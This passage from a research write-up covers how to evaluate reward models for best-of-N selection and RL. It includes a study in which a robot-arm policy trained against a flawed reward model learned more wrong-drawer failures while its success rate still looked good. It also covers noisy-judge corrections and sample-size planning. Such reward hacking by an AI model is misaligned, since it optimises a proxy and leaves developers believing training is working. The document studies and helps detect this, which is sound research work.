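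Accuracy did so well here because the failing reward models were poor at judging code in general. Tail excess should outperform accuracy more clearly when a flaw affects only the top of the ranking, as in the invented models A and B.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 68% | 63% |
| Tail excess, top 12.5% | +0.19 | +0.18 |
| Tail excess, top 2% | −0.20 | +0.20 |

Model A passes a test on the top eighth of answers, but using it to pick the best of 64 answers gives worse results than picking at random. The fraction tested therefore has to match the N that will be used in best-of-N selection. For best-of-64, that is roughly the top 2%, and a pool of 32 answers is too small to test it.

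With a suitable fraction, tail excess shows where a fault is, which accuracy does not, and roughly which values of N are at risk. Stretching or compressing the scores does not change tail excess. Measuring it requires graded answers, but the poor result for score spread suggests that scores alone cannot replace them.

The cap had little advantage over a simpler remedy that Gui and colleagues also tried, which keeps all 32 answers and picks one at random, with better odds for higher-ranked answers. Across all 65 combinations of model and task, the cap gained 0.85 percentage points over best-of-32 and the simpler remedy gained 0.68, but the difference between them is not reliable. In the six combinations with negative tail excess, both gained about nine points.

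### Failures that an average hides

Accuracy can also look good because most bad answers are easy to recognise. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer, a reward model that scores camera images of the attempt. Robometer separated successes from failures with an AUC of 0.850. But when the failures were attempts that opened the wrong drawer, the AUC was only 0.539, barely better than guessing.

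The overall AUC is an average over the kinds of failure, weighted by how common each is. Wrong-drawer attempts made up about 17% of failures, so the AUC for the rest must have been about 0.91. In most of the other failures, the arm had made little progress, which is easy to detect.

| Training signal | Change in successes (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
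| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

A developer who watched only the success rate would have thought training was going well. The comparison run, which used the true signal, shows that the reward model caused the extra failures.

Luo and colleagues also predicted such failures before training. Under a KL penalty, an outcome becomes more common if it scores higher than the outcomes it can replace. Wrong-drawer attempts scored no higher than successes, but they scored far above the many attempts that made no progress. On a second task, stacking a cube, the researchers used this rule to predict in which of three layouts training would make wrong-cube stacks more common. Those stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that layout and did not rise in the other two.

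The same check would work for a chat model. A developer could sort the original model's answers by type of fault and compare each type's average score with the average for all answers. The check covers only faults already in the original model's answers, so it cannot replace a training run.

### Correcting for a noisy judge

All these measurements need true quality, and for open-ended prompts a judge has to supply it. A judge's random mistakes make an ensemble look less diverse than it is, just as a noisy gold model's do. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab show why. Let e_j be the true error of ensemble member j, and let the judge's grade be true quality plus a mistake η. The member's measured error is its score minus the judge's grade:

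measured error of member j = e_j − η

The same −η appears in every member's measured error. If the judge grades an answer 2 points too low, all the members seem to overrate it by 2, just as they would if they shared a mistake. The judge's error doesn't change the members' disagreement, because η cancels when we subtract one member's measured error from another's.

A second judge, with its own mistake η₂, removes this distortion. The researcher measures member j's error against the first judge and member k's against the second:

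covariance of (e_j − η₁) and (e_k − η₂) = covariance of e_j and e_k

This holds if the judges' mistakes are independent of each other and of the members' errors. If the judges share mistakes, the covariance between η₁ and η₂ remains, and the members seem to share more error than they do. If a judge shares mistakes with the members, the bias is in the opposite direction, and the members look more accurate than they are. Afrin and Shihab consider the method most credible when the two judges work differently, such as when one is an exact checker and the other is a learned judge.

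So far, the correction has worked only in simulation, where the corrected variance stayed within 0.002 of the true value of 0.625 at every noise level. Grades from two real judges, learned models of different families, had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one of the judges was a poor guide to quality on the latter.

Comparing the quality of the answers two designs select doesn't need this correction, because the judge's independent mistakes add noise without favouring either design. But mistakes the judge shares with one design bias the result.

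### A decisive test of one design choice

No published comparison settles whether a design choice such as averaging five heads makes the top of the ranking less reliable. A test that could settle this would keep everything else fixed. Researchers would train both designs from the same backbone on the same preference data in the same order, using several seeds for each. To test five-head averaging, they should compare a version that updates every head at each step with one that updates only two, since the update scheme might have caused the loss that Chen and colleagues saw.

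The designs should also have equal average accuracy, or a difference in reliability under strong selection could simply reflect a better reward model overall. The researchers could save checkpoints during training and compare those with matching accuracy on new pairs. At 70% accuracy, estimating accuracy with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,000 pairs, and reducing the error to half a point takes 8,400. Stopping one design's training earlier could change it in other ways, so the researchers should also report results from the end of training.

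Both designs would then score the same pools of answers to tasks with an exact checker. For a pool of K answers in ascending order of score, with c_j equal to 1 if answer j is right and 0 otherwise, Gui and colleagues estimate the best-of-N result for a prompt as

Σ c_j × C(j − 1, N − 1) / C(K, N), with j running from N to K

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Answer j wins if the sample contains it and the other N − 1 answers all rank below it. So one pool gives the whole curve up to N = K without new sampling for each N.

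The pool still has to be several times larger than the N of interest, because the top answer's weight in the sum is N/K. When K = N, the estimate depends on one answer per prompt. When K = 4N, the top answer has 25% of the weight, and the estimate is about as precise as an average of seven answers. For best-of-256, this means a pool of about 1,000 answers per prompt. The 20 highest-scoring answers then have 99.7% of the weight, so if people or a paid judge do the grading, they can skip most of the pool.

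Researchers should choose one or two values of N in advance. If they search the whole curve for the largest gap between the designs, they need wider confidence intervals to account for the search.

### How many prompts and training seeds

Suppose that one design's selected answers are right about 70% of the time and the other's differ by 3 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% level, with separate prompts for each design, the number of prompts per design is

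n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.03² ≈ 3,700

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance.

Using the same prompts for both designs lowers this number, because prompts that both get right or both get wrong add no noise to the difference. What matters is the share s of prompts on which exactly one design's answer is right:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s − 0.03²) / 0.03²

| Prompts on which exactly one design is right | Prompts needed |
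|---|---|
| 42% (results unrelated) | 3,650 |
| 20% | 1,730 |
| 10% | 860 |
| 5% | 430 |

Two reward models with the same backbone and data will often pick the same answer or equally good ones, so the lower rows are plausible. Estimating the curve from a large pool reduces the noise further. With a share of 10% and only 100 prompts, the size of Chen and colleagues' main benchmark, the smallest difference a test like this could reliably detect is eight or nine points.

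More prompts do not reduce the variation between training runs. Detecting a 3-point difference with 80% power requires a standard error of at most 3/2.8, or 1.07 points, including variation from both prompts and seeds. The next table assumes a standard deviation of 1.5 points for results across seeds and 30 points for the difference between the designs across prompts, which is about what a share of 10% implies.

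| Training seeds per design | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | No number is enough |
| 5 | 3,600 |
| 8 | 1,500 |
| 10 | 1,300 |
| 20 | 980 |

These figures are slightly optimistic for small numbers of seeds, because the researchers also have to estimate the seed-to-seed variation from those few runs. Going from five seeds to eight cuts the number of prompts needed by more than half.

The last part of the test is to run reinforcement learning against both designs, from the same starting model, with the same settings and for long enough to pass the peak. Luo and colleagues' study is a good example because it repeated each training run with different seeds, included runs on the true reward and counted a specific failure as well as successes. The number of runs limits how small the p-value can be. With five runs per design, there are 252 ways to divide the ten results into two groups of five,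 so the smallest p-value from a two-sided permutation test is 2/252, or 0.008, which Luo and colleagues obtained. With three runs per design, there are only 20 ways, so the smallest p-value is 0.10, however large the difference between the designs.
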